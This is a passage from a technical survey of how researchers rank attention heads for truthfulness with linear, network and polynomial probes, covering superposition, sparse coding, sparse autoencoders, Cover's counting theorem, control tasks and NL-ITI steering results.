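The fourth head's activation is $(cy,\ c)$, where the context $c$ is 1 in 70 percent of cases and −1 in the rest. True examples lie on the right in the common context and on the left in the rare one. Swapping left with right and true with false leaves the data unchanged, so logistic regression gives the second coordinate no weight and has no offset. It classifies by the sign of the first coordinate and is right in 70 percent of cases. The best line is right in 85 percent, misclassifying only the false examples in the rare context. The product of the two coordinates is $c^2y=y$, so it gives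 the correct label for every example.

The covariance correction cannot help here. True examples spread along one diagonal and false examples along the other, and pooling the two classes cancels the difference. The pooled $\Sigma$ is 0.84 times the identity matrix, so the corrected vector points the same way as the uncorrected one. A quadratic probe could use the difference in spread between the classes.

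*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports reversals like this in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers trained logistic regression to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions asked without any earlier conversation. When a prompt announced "opposite day" and gave examples of reversed answers, the non-factual answers scored higher. The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a direction consistent across both settings, but this did not prevent reversals elsewhere. When they replayed a conversation in which the model had made grand spiritual claims about chakras, the scores for questions about chakras still reversed, while those for general questions stayed roughly the same.

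The accuracy of Gemma's own answers to the chakra questions also fell, from 77.8 percent to zero, so the direction may follow the role the model is playing rather than the truth. The experiments covered few conversations and used the residual stream, not single heads. They don't establish whether the same activation contains the context in a form that a product rule could use.

Probe accuracy can be low on pooled data but much higher within subgroups. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to equalise the class averages for one attribute of face images. In all four vision models tested, classifiers could still detect that attribute among images that shared a second attribute. Because the equal averages were created artificially, the experiment doesn't show how often such cases arise naturally. But it suggests a check for a head ranking that takes little compute,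 which is to train the probe separately on known subgroups, such as affirmative and negated answers. On the fourth head, separate linear probes for the two contexts would each score 100 percent.

### When the order of two heads is wrong

A fifth head has activation $(y+e_1,\ e_2)$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent normal noise terms, each with a standard deviation of 1.48. Logistic regression gets 75 percent accuracy on this head, and no other rule can do better.

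| Head | Logistic regression (%) | Best line (%) | Best possible (%) | Mean-difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 100 | 100 | 100 | (2, 0) |
| Exclusive-or | 50 | 75 | 100 | (0, 0) |
| Ring and disc | 50 | 70 | 100 | (0, 0) |
| Reversal | 70 | 85 | 100 | (0.8, 0) |
| Noisy | 75 | 75 | 75 | (2, 0) |

The linear ranking places the noisy head above the reversal head, although the reversal head determines the label completely. In general, let $L$ be a head's accuracy under logistic regression, $B$ its best possible accuracy, and $g=B-L$ the gap between them. If head 1 has the higher linear accuracy, then

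$$B_2-B_1=(g_2-g_1)-(L_1-L_2).$$

The linear ranking is wrong whenever head 2's gap exceeds head 1's gap by more than head 1's lead in linear accuracy. Here head 1, the noisy head, leads by 5 points, but the gap for head 2, the reversal head, is 30 points larger.

Nonlinear structure alone does not make a linear ranking wrong. If the linear probe scored every head ten points too low, the order would stay the same. Even if the order changed, a method that steers the top 48 heads would be affected only if a head moved into or out of that group. But when heads have similar scores, small differences in how much the probe underestimates each one can change their order. In IBM's rerun of ITI, the heads ranked second to tenth were within one percentage point of one another, so a one-point difference in underestimation could reorder them.

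Part of the gap can also come from the training loss rather than the linear boundary. If the heads were ranked by the accuracy of the best possible line, the reversal head would score 85 percent, and the noisy and exclusive-or heads would tie at 75 percent.

Nobody knows $B$ for a real head, but a flexible classifier's accuracy on enough held-out data gives an approximate lower limit on it. If ranking two heads by this accuracy reverses their linear order, that is evidence that the linear order was wrong, though a better classifier might reverse them again.

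### What a constant shift can do

The mean-difference vector is zero on the exclusive-or and ring heads, as with the three points on a line, so ITI adds nothing. By the theorem in *LEACE*, logistic regression with unlimited data ends at zero weights exactly when the class averages are equal, and so when the mean-difference vector is zero. Mean-difference steering therefore has no effect on any head where logistic regression can learn nothing. A more flexible probe would find the exclusive-or and ring heads, but the standard intervention could not use them.

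Other constant vectors also have problems. A shift of $(2,0)$ on the exclusive-or head, like a shift of 1 on that line, corrects one activation but makes another wrong. The larger shift $(2,2)$ gives all four activations a positive product, but it moves three of them to points that the head never produces without the shift, $(3,3)$, $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$. We can't infer from the classifier's rule how later layers would respond there.

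The reversal head has a usable vector, $(0.8,0)$, but the effect of adding it depends on the context. Suppose the steering strength makes the shift $(2,0)$. Every activation then ends up on the true side in the common context and on the false side in the rare one. The overall share of activations on the true side rises from 50 to 70 percent, so an average score would improve even though steering had done harm in 30 percent of contexts.

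Lampinen and colleagues found a similar dependence in Gemma 3. With no earlier conversation, steering along one direction made the model more inclined to answer yes. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it less inclined to answer yes. But in a conversation about consciousness, the effect was much the same as with no conversation.

Adding the vector $(2c,0)$, whose sign changes with the context, would move every false activation of the reversal head to the true side and keep the true ones there. IDEEA, which selects a vector to suit the current activation, could in principle find such a rule. Finding heads with a more flexible probe may therefore help only if the intervention is also more flexible.

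### Too few examples

The percentages above assume unlimited data. With few examples a hyperplane can separate even random labels, and the limit for a 128-number head, around 256 examples, comes from a counting theorem. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways to divide $N$ points in $D$ dimensions into two classes that a hyperplane through the origin can separate. If the points are in general position, meaning that any $D$ of them are linearly independent, the number is

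$$C(N,D)=2\sum_{k=0}^{D-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the first $N$ points extends to at least one separable labelling of $N+1$ points. It extends to two if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a tiny tilt can then put that point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through the point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(N,D-1)$ such labellings, and

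$$C(N+1,D)=C(N,D)+C(N,D-1).$$

An offset counts as one extra dimension, so four points in the plane, no three of them on a line, have $N=4$ and $D=3$. The formula then gives 14 separable labellings out of 16. When the points are the corners of a square, the two inseparable labellings are exclusive-or and its negation.

Dividing $C(N,D)$ by $2^N$ gives the probability that a hyperplane can separate randomly labelled points. At $N=2D$ this probability is one half. For a head with 128 coordinates and a probe without an offset, the probability falls from above 99.9 percent with 200 examples to about 0.5 percent with 300. If a researcher adds 126 coordinates of noise to the exclusive-or head and trains a probe on 200 examples, the probe will almost certainly fit them perfectly, but so would a probe on 128 coordinates of noise.

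A perfect fit near this limit is weak evidence that a probe will classify new examples correctly. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if the class it is assigned depends on which separating hyperplane is chosen. By his formula, about 90 percent of new points would be ambiguous given 256 randomly labelled training points that happen to be separable.

ITI's single-head probes have far more training pairs than this. But the limit is much higher for curved boundaries, because Cover's count depends on the number of adjustable coefficients. A general quadratic boundary in 128 dimensions has 8,385 coefficients, so it could usually separate up to about 16,770 randomly labelled points in general position, nearly three times the 5,918 pairs in the whole dataset.

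## When a head holds more features than it has dimensions

A linear probe fails on the exclusive-or and ring heads because neither has a separate direction for the label. A probe can also fall short when every feature has its own direction, if the head holds more features than it has dimensions, a condition called superposition. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that under superposition, a model can store a feature linearly without making it linearly readable.

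### Storing a feature and reading it back

Let $z$ list the values of $m$ features for some input, and let $y$ be an activation of $d$ numbers (in this section $y$ is not a label). The features are stored linearly if the activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions:

$$y = Wz = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, w_i,$$

where the column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call this linear representation. They distinguish it from linear accessibility, which requires a fixed list of weights $b_i$ for each feature such that $b_i \cdot y$ is always close to $z_i$. Substituting the sum for $y$ gives

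$$b_i \cdot y = (b_i \cdot w_i)\,z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (b_i \cdot w_j)\,z_j.$$

The second term is interference from the other features. If the directions are linearly independent, which requires $m \le d$, some choice of weights removes it, even when the directions overlap. When $m > d$, at least one feature has interference that no choice of weights removes.

If features are sparse, meaning only $k$ of the $m$ features are active (nonzero) on any one input, only those $k$ can interfere. Sparsity also makes nonlinear recovery possible. When $m > d$, infinitely many lists $z$ produce the same $y$, but for a suitable $W$ only one of them has $k$ or fewer active features.

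Interference matters less for classifying a feature as active or inactive than for estimating its value, and ranking heads requires only the classification. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features share one number, $y = z_1 - z_2$. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The best linear estimate of $z_1$ explains only half its variance, however small $p$ is, while a rectified linear unit explains nearly all of it when $p$ is small. But a linear classifier with a cut-off between 0 and 1 makes a mistake only when both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$, and the rectified unit fails on the same inputs.

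### How a flat boundary bends

The smallest example that Barin-Pacela and colleagues analyse has three features and two dimensions. At most two features are active at once, each with a value spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is positive when $z_1 > 0.5$. Their formula covers a range of angles. A convenient case has the directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (2,\,0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

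Suppose the training examples pair feature 1 with feature 2, or feature 2 with feature 3, but never feature 1 with feature 3. A probe with weights $(1, -1/\sqrt3)$ computes $2z_1 - z_3$. With a cut-off at 1, it classifies every training example correctly because $z_3$ is zero whenever feature 1 is active. On new examples that pair features 1 and 3, it gives a positive answer only when $z_1 > (1+z_3)/2$. It misses half the positive examples, and its accuracy falls to 75 percent.

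Adding the missing combination to the training data does not make the classes linearly separable. The feature lists $(0.6, 1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0, 1)$ are both positive, but the midpoint of their activations is the activation for $(0.35, 0, 0)$, which is negative, so the convex hulls of the two classes meet. The correct boundary has a corner, because an example is positive when either $2z_1 - z_2$ or $2z_1 - z_3$ exceeds 1. Two neurons in the next layer could compute this rule, each outputting the amount by which one of the two scores exceeds 1.

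Even so, a straight line that labels an activation positive when its first coordinate exceeds 0.75 correctly classifies about 94 percent of the examples that contain feature 1, in either pairing, and all of the others. The bend lowers accuracy by about 6 points, while the untested combination lowered it by 25. Head rankings use validation examples of the same kind as the training examples, so they would reflect the small loss but not the large one.

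Superposition also differs from the exclusive-or case because a constant shift can raise one feature regardless of the others' values. Adding $c\,w_1$ to an activation gives $Wz + c\,w_1$, which is the activation for the same features with $z_1$ raised by $c$. If the other features are unrelated to the label, the mean-difference vector points along $w_1$, so the usual steering method pushes in the right direction. A crowded head could therefore rank low and still be a good place to steer. If another feature tends to accompany the label, though, the mean-difference vector will also include part of that feature's direction.

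### How many dimensions reading takes

Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a sparse list from fewer measurements than it has entries. Its classical results say that about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough to recover all the features by a nonlinear method. Garg and colleagues proved that linear recovery needs at least about

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

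dimensions, and that about $k^2\log m$ are enough.

The $k^2$ comes from allowing for the worst case, in which $k$ features all interfere in the same direction. Keeping each overlap below $\epsilon/k$ is then enough to keep the total interference below a tolerance $\epsilon$. Random directions overlap this little once $d$ is around $\log m$ divided by $(\epsilon/k)^2$, which is $k^2\log m/\epsilon^2$. For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues show that with far fewer dimensions, some probe must overlap by more than $\epsilon/k$ with at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates those $k$ features together pushes the interference above $\epsilon$.

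Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the gap with a million features ($m$), 100 of them ($k$) active at once. Nonlinear recovery then takes about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, and a typical residual stream of 4,096 lies between the two. Both figures come from setting the unknown constants in the bounds to 1, which gives $100\ln(10{,}000) \approx 921$ and $(100^2/\ln 100)\ln(10{,}000) = 20{,}000$. The example also falls outside Garg and colleagues' theorem for features with continuous values, which assumes that $\epsilon$ exceeds $\sqrt5\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt m$. That is about 2.2 here, although no feature value exceeds 1. Their version for yes-or-no features requires only $k < \sqrt m$, which holds here. The two figures are more useful for showing how the requirements grow than as thresholds for a real model.

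The linear bound also covers every feature and every combination of $k$ active ones. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) relaxes this requirement by fixing the active features and drawing the directions at random. The overlaps between directions then partly cancel, so the total interference grows like $\sqrt k$ instead of $k$, and a multiple of $k\log m$ dimensions is enough for linear reading with high probability. Most of the extra dimensions linear recovery needs therefore come from guaranteeing that it works even for the worst combinations.

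### What this suggests for 128 numbers

Nobody knows how many features an attention head holds or how many are active at once. A head's value matrix compresses a stream of 4,096 numbers to 128, and it may discard most of the stream's features or squeeze many of them together. If a head held 1,024 features, the same formulas with constants of 1 would allow linear recovery of all of them with up to 7 active at once, and nonlinear recovery with up to 39. (Vompa's simulations include this combination of 1,024 features and 128 dimensions.)

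Ranking heads for truthfulness requires reading only one feature, and the accuracy of that reading declines gradually as more features become active. Suppose the directions are random and of unit length, the labelled feature is 0 or 1 equally often, and $k$ other features are active with value 1. The interference in a probe along the labelled direction has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/128}$. With a cut-off at one half, the probe is right about 96 percent of the time when $k$ is 10 and about 82 percent when $k$ is 39. A trained probe can do better if a few common features cause most of the interference, because training can adjust its weights to avoid those features.

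So superposition alone would probably not reduce probe accuracy to chance on a head that stores truthfulness. It could still change how heads rank, because a head with a weak truthfulness signal and few other active features could outrank a head with a strong signal and many other active features.

High probe accuracy is also ambiguous, because a varied enough set of 128 numbers may make a label readable even if the model hasn't learned to store it as a prominent direction. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) describes a simulation that passed two variables through untrained random networks. Once the networks were about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly, although in wide networks linear functions of the variables accounted for only about a fifth of the variance in the activations.

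### Testing probes on new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran larger versions of the three-feature test on synthetic data, with a random $W$ and the same label, $z_1 > 0.5$. Whenever feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the feature list in training and from the second half in testing.

The researchers compared a linear probe with two methods that first try to recover the features and then apply logistic regression to the result. One of these, sparse coding, solves a separate optimisation problem for every activation:

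$$\hat z = \arg\min_{z}\ \tfrac12\lVert y - Wz\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards leaving features at zero. Solving the problem requires a dictionary, the matrix $W$ of feature directions. In an "oracle" condition, the researchers supplied the true dictionary. Otherwise, they learned one from the data by alternating between estimating the features and updating the directions.

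With the true dictionary, sparse coding classified about 97 percent of the new combinations correctly at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, so the activations still contained the information. With a learned dictionary, it scored 92 percent for up to 500 features, while the linear probe scored 83 percent. In another test, with 100 features in 47 dimensions and 10 active, sparse coding scored 88 percent and the linear probe 68 percent once there were enough training examples. But with thousands of features, the learned dictionary was poor and sparse coding did worse than the linear probe.

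The results at 10,000 features also show that a linear probe can do well on a single target even when linear recovery of the full set of features fails. Linear estimates of all the features had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the true values. Yet the linear estimate of feature 1 had an AUC of about 0.93 for the label, even on combinations absent from training.

### Sparse autoencoders as a remedy

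Sparse autoencoders are a much faster alternative to sparse coding. A trained encoder computes a weighted sum of the activation for each direction in a learned dictionary, then applies a threshold, giving a long list of values called latents. A decoder multiplies the latents by the dictionary to rebuild the activation. If each latent matched one feature, a researcher could look for the latent that tracks truthfulness and ignore the interference.

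Garg and colleagues proved that adding an offset and an increasing activation function to a linear readout does not reduce the order of the number of dimensions required. Vompa points out that each latent of a standard sparse autoencoder, on its own, therefore has the same limit as a linear probe. A classifier that combines several latents can form a nonlinear boundary, but only if the latents provide the pieces needed to build it.

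Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with residual-stream activations from Gemma 2 9B. For each task they picked the sparse-autoencoder latents whose averages differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained logistic regression on those. They then simulated a practitioner who chose among several methods by validation AUC. The practitioner chose a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, and adding that option slightly lowered the average test AUC. Adding it did not help on average when training data were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. With noisy labels, logistic regression on the raw activations did better than the sparse-autoencoder probes in a direct comparison.

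Ordinary logistic regression also did better overall on eight tasks with altered test data. One latent identified sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The latent did not respond to the French phrase. Its direction seems to have represented something narrower than the concept of a living room.

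Kantamneni and colleagues caution that probing is only a proxy for how useful sparse autoencoders are, and that even a perfect set of features might give only a mild advantage over a linear probe. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the poor results to how the autoencoders learn rather than to sparse coding in general.

### The dictionary as the weak point

To test whether the encoder or the dictionary was at fault, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with sparse coding. For most types of autoencoder, this hardly improved the recovered features, which suggests that the encoder was not the main problem. The correlation with the true features stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while sparse coding with its own learned dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems. The autoencoders' learned directions had the right lengths but pointed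 the wrong way, and correcting the lengths made no difference.

The encoders also performed badly. With 5,000 features and 10 active, one common type switched on about 120 latents, of which roughly one was correct. In the three-feature example, a larger encoder reconstructed familiar combinations almost perfectly but assigned every new combination to a familiar one. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a better encoder cannot make up for a wrong dictionary. An autoencoder that keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents was an exception on small problems, where its dictionary was nearly right. At 5,000 features, neither the autoencoders nor sparse coding learned good directions, so identifying the dictionary as the problem did not fix it.

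The true dictionary of a real language model is unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could compare only classification accuracy for these models. They used residual-stream activations on eight text-classification datasets. The figures are average accuracies in percent.

| Model | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder | Sparse coding, learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21 | 92.21 | 92.38 |
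| Gemma 2 2B | 95.62 | 94.63 | 95.79 |

On Gemma, sparse coding beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. Sparse coding's average lead over the linear probe was 0.17 points on both models. On Pythia, the linear probe's accuracy varied by about that much between three runs. A corrigendum changes how the paper presents the uncertainty in the Gemma results but not the paper's claims.

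These datasets do not hold out particular combinations of concepts, so they cannot test for the large failure seen in the synthetic experiments. On familiar combinations, the lead may be tiny because superposition does little harm to a linear probe on labels such as a review's sentiment or a text's language, or because the learned dictionaries are still too poor to recover what the probe misses. Neither experiment on real models probed single heads. A head has a quarter as many dimensions as Pythia-70M's 512-dimensional residual stream, so interference could be stronger there, unless the head also carries far fewer features.

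## Replacing logistic regression with a curved classifier

Sparse coding changes the final classifier's input but keeps the classifier linear. When no hyperplane separates the classes, researchers can instead keep the head's original activation as input and use a classifier with a curved boundary. They have tried small neural networks, which can approximate almost any boundary, and polynomials, whose flexibility the researcher fixes in advance. Both can fit training data that logistic regression cannot. Showing that they rank heads better is harder, because the extra accuracy may come from the classifier rather than the head.

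### A small network for each head

*Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues, 2024) introduced NL-ITI, a version of ITI that replaces the logistic regression on each head with a small neural network and averages activations over several tokens instead of taking only the last one.

The network that worked best had one hidden layer between the head's 128 numbers and the output:

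$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot g(Ah + c) + b\big).$$

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the activation, using one row of $A$ as the weights, and applies the nonlinear function $g$ to the result. Without $g$, the formula would reduce to a linear probe. Larger networks did worse, probably because they overfitted the limited training data, about 800 samples according to Hoscilowicz and colleagues. With 128 inputs, even a network with seven hidden units has 911 parameters.

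Averaging over the last four tokens worked best for training probes, and over the last six for computing the steering vectors. The intervention was still linear because it added a constant vector to each of the top heads.

The TruthfulQA tests of the method used the chat version of Llama 2 7B and a prompt with worked examples, so the scores are higher than those for the original LLaMA.

| Method | Probe | Averages tokens | MC1 (%) | KL |
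|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | – | 33.54 | 0 |
| ITI | Logistic regression | No | 36.35 | 0.40 |
| Token averaging alone | Logistic regression | Yes | 42.96 | 0.25 |
| Network probe alone | Network | No | 40.75 | 1.40 |
| NL-ITI | Network | Yes | 50.19 | 0.43 |

Compared with ITI, the network alone adds 4.4 points, token averaging alone adds 6.6, and the two together add 13.8. The network's share depends on the order in which one counts the changes, because it adds 7.2 points when token averaging is already in place. Averaging the two orders credits the network with 5.8 points and token averaging with 8.0. If each score comes from all 817 questions, its standard error is about 1.7 points, so it's not clear which change helps more, or whether they really reinforce each other. (The paper's abstract gives the relative improvement over ITI as 16 percent, but the scores in its table imply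 38 percent.)

Used alone, the network probe gained 4.4 points but produced a KL divergence of 1.40, 3.5 times ITI's. Its contribution is harder to judge because it also disturbed the model's predictions much more. Hoscilowicz and colleagues report that NL-ITI beat ITI at every level of divergence they tried, but NL-ITI combines both changes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the network's effect.

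The high divergence may occur because ITI uses only the direction of the mean-difference vector, not its length. If a head's true and false examples have nearly the same average, the vector's direction is mostly sampling noise, but ITI still pushes as much as it does for any other head. A network probe can rank such a head highly, whereas logistic regression would not. Hoscilowicz and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it applies only if NL-ITI scales its vectors as ITI does.

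The network affects steering only by changing which heads enter the top group. Its gain must therefore come from adding heads that have a useful mean-difference vector but that logistic regression ranked too low, or from dropping heads that it ranked too high. Heads with equal class averages have no such vector, so adding them can't produce the gain.

NL-ITI also improved the model's scores on three other multiple-choice benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, the model scored 27.3 percent without steering, 30.5 percent with ITI and 33.9 percent with NL-ITI. NL-ITI raised the ARC score by 3.1 points and the MMLU score by 1.8, while ITI slightly lowered the ARC score and barely changed the MMLU score. The full method's gains were therefore not due only to quirks of TruthfulQA, although these tests don't separate the effect of the network from that of the averaging.

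### The first six layers

The network's advantage in probe accuracy was greatest in the first six layers. Hoscilowicz and colleagues concluded that knowledge about truth is spread across many more heads than linear probing suggests. Their accuracy maps smooth scores across neighbouring heads, so they show that the gain in accuracy differed between regions of the model, but not which individual heads gained.

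We would expect higher accuracy in early layers if the model encoded truth there in a curved form, but also if the probe had learned the task for itself. The first few layers have done little processing, so their heads mostly carry information about which words appear in the text, and a network could learn to judge the answers from those words. This would not be hard, since Namjoo and colleagues classified most answers correctly from six surface features alone.

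### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn for itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks, to predict each word's part of speech from its activation, choosing among 45 tags.

To build the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, drawn in proportion to how often each tag occurs in real text, and used that tag wherever the word appeared. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, every "dog" in the training and test sentences was labelled an adverb. The tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. It can only guess the tags of words that did not occur in training.

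The linear probe had by far the highest selectivity, which is the gap between the two accuracies:

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but 21.6 points more accurate on the control. The 0.1-point gain is therefore no reason to think that ELMo encodes parts of speech in a curved form. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the real task very little and removed more than half of the network's extra ability to memorise. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting, did not reliably make networks more selective. Hewitt and Liang concluded that reducing the gap between training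 and test accuracy is not enough to make a probe selective.

Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher on accuracy only because it made the identity of each word easier to recover. Accuracy could mislead a ranking of attention heads in the same way. Selectivity is not necessarily the better score for ranking, because a head that carries word identity scores lower even if it also carries information about truth.

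A control task for truthfulness has to assign its random labels to something that recurs across question-and-answer pairs, such as the last word of the answer. If each pair received its own random label, every probe would score about 50 percent on new pairs, however flexible it was, because the training labels would be unrelated to the new ones. A researcher could train the same network on the control task for all 1,024 heads and subtract the control score from the truthfulness score for each head, which would roughly double the compute needed for probing.

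Hoscilowicz and colleagues report no such control. They noticed that larger networks overfitted, but a network that generalises well may still be learning from the words. Their best evidence that the network found something useful is that steering improved when they used it to choose the heads. That improvement was measured for the chosen heads as a group, so it does not show that the early-layer accuracies reflect information about truth.

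Even high selectivity on a control task would not show whether the head or the probe had combined the information. If a head stores the two factors of an exclusive-or separately, as in the earlier example of negated statements about cities, a neural network probe can combine them without memorising any words, so its selectivity could still be high.

### Why the choice of coordinates leads to polynomials

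*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) starts from two properties that a family of probes should have, instead of limiting a network's size by trial and error. The first is that the family should not depend on the coordinates in which a model happens to store its information.

The final layer gives the clearest reason. Suppose two models each apply a linear map to their last activations to get output scores, and the scores are identical for every input. Lee and Kondor prove that, if the activations and the maps use all the available dimensions, the two sets of activations can differ only by an invertible affine transformation, $h \mapsto Ah + b$, which may rotate, stretch, mix and shift the coordinates. The models' behaviour gives no reason to prefer one set of activations over the other, so a family of probes that contains $f(h)$ should also contain $f(Ah+b)$.

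Their proof covers only the final layer, and they note that middle layers may have different symmetries. But part of the argument holds exactly for an attention head. If we multiply the head's value matrix by any invertible matrix $M$ and replace $W_O$ with $W_O M^{-1}$, the head adds the same vector to the residual stream, but its 128 numbers change from $h$ to $Mh$. The individual coordinates of a head therefore have no special status.

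The second property is limited size. The family must consist of all weighted sums of some finite list of functions, which prevents it from fitting arbitrary boundaries. Lee and Kondor prove that, apart from the trivial family containing only zero, the only families with both properties are those consisting of all polynomials up to some fixed degree.

The main idea is visible with a single coordinate:

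- Shifting $|x|$ gives $|x-1|$, $|x-2|$ and so on. Each has its corner in a new place, so none is a weighted sum of the others, and no finite list can cover them all.
- Shifting $e^x$ only multiplies it by a constant, but stretching it gives $e^{2x}$, $e^{3x}$ and so on, which again never ends.
- Shifting and stretching $x^2$ gives only multiples of $x^2$, $x$ and 1, so a list of three functions is enough.

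With several coordinates, mixing them turns $h_1^2$ into something like $h_1^2 + 2h_1h_2 + h_2^2$. The family must therefore contain every product of a given degree, and shifting the coordinates adds the products of every lower degree. Degree 1 gives the linear probe, and degree 2 is the smallest extension of it.

A network with a fixed number of hidden units also passes the first condition, because its first layer can absorb any affine change, so this result doesn't show that network probes depend on coordinates. The network fails the second condition because the sum of two such networks may need twice as many units. A probe with a Gaussian kernel does depend on coordinates, because it scores a new activation by its distance from the training examples, and stretching one coordinate changes which examples are close. The quadratic kernel $(1 + h \cdot h')^2$ gives ordinary degree-2 polynomials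 without writing out every product. But the usual penalty on large weights makes any of these probes, including logistic regression, somewhat sensitive to the coordinates.

### Quadratic probes and their size

A general quadratic probe computes the score

$$f(h) = \sum_{i \le j} q_{ij}\,h_i h_j + \theta \cdot h + b.$$

A quadratic probe on a head with 128 coordinates has 8,385 coefficients: 8,256 for products of two coordinates (including squares), 128 for linear terms and one for the offset. In general, a polynomial of degree $\ell$ in $n$ inputs has $\binom{n+\ell}{\ell}$ coefficients, so a cubic probe would have 366,145. ITI trained each probe on about 4,734 pairs, so even a quadratic probe would have more coefficients than training examples.

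*LEACE* proves that a linear probe learns nothing when the class averages are equal. The theorem also applies to quadratic probes, because fitting one by logistic regression is the same as fitting a linear probe to the coordinates and all their products. With unlimited data, a quadratic probe therefore learns nothing only if the true and false examples have the same averages and covariance matrices.

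Lee and Kondor reduce the number of coefficients by allowing only $R$ products of weighted sums:

$$f(h) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} (u_r \cdot h)(v_r \cdot h) + \theta \cdot h + b.$$

With 128 inputs and $R=1$, the classifier has 385 coefficients, and each further product adds 256. One product is enough for the exclusive-or and reversal heads constructed earlier, but the ring needs two.

This restriction still holds after a change of coordinates, because a weighted sum of the new coordinates is also a weighted sum of the old ones. Limiting the probe to a few products of individual coordinates, however, ties it to the coordinates in which they were chosen. In a synthetic test with 64 dimensions, Lee and Kondor fitted a full quadratic, changed the coordinates, and converted the coefficients by algebra. The scores before and after the change matched to within about $10^{-11}$. A probe that could use only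 the 50 products chosen in the old coordinates had an average $R^2$ of −18.3 in the new ones, far worse than always predicting the mean.

Some curved arrangements need a higher degree. On a circle, a polynomial of degree $d$ can change sign at most $2d$ times. The label "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" changes six times over a week, counting the change from Sunday back to Monday. If the days lie in order on a circle, a cubic can therefore separate those three days from the other four, but a quadratic cannot. Lee and Kondor tested this kind of limit with labels that alternate $N$ times around a circle, for $N$ from 2 to 8. Polynomials of degree $N-1$ did no better than chance, while those of degree $N$ classified at least 98.5 percent of new points correctly.

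### Agreement between subject and verb

For a test on language models, Lee and Kondor chose subject-verb agreement as the label. An English subject and verb agree if both are singular or both are plural. If singular is coded as 1 and plural as −1, agreement is the product of the two values, so it is another exclusive-or.

They trained 30 linear probes on the activations of single tokens in three Pythia models and applied all 30 to the subject and to the verb. A second classifier used the resulting 60 scores to predict whether the two words agreed. The subject and verb always came from different sentences, even when they agreed, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising words from the same sentence. The table gives the AUC of three versions of the second classifier.

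| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | One product | Gain of one product over linear (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 |

The linear classifier probably beats 0.5 because the four combinations of singular and plural are not equally common. The full quadratic did worse on new examples, even though it contains every one-product rule as a special case. It has 1,891 coefficients for 60 inputs, and its training AUC was at least 0.995 on every model, so it had overfitted. A full quadratic may therefore add little to a head's score because the probe had too few examples, even if the head's information is not linear.

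The gains of 16.8 to 20.0 points show that a low-rank quadratic can recover a product from real activations. They are weaker evidence of how often models store information as an uncomputed product, because Lee and Kondor chose the label for that property and took the two factors from different tokens. Lee and Kondor also gave the classifier the output of 30 trained probes. When they trained linear and product-based classifiers on the raw activations of the two words instead, the AUC was 20 to 32 points lower than with one product of the probe scores. Someone who ranks heads for truthfulness has only the raw activations, unless they already know which features make up the label.

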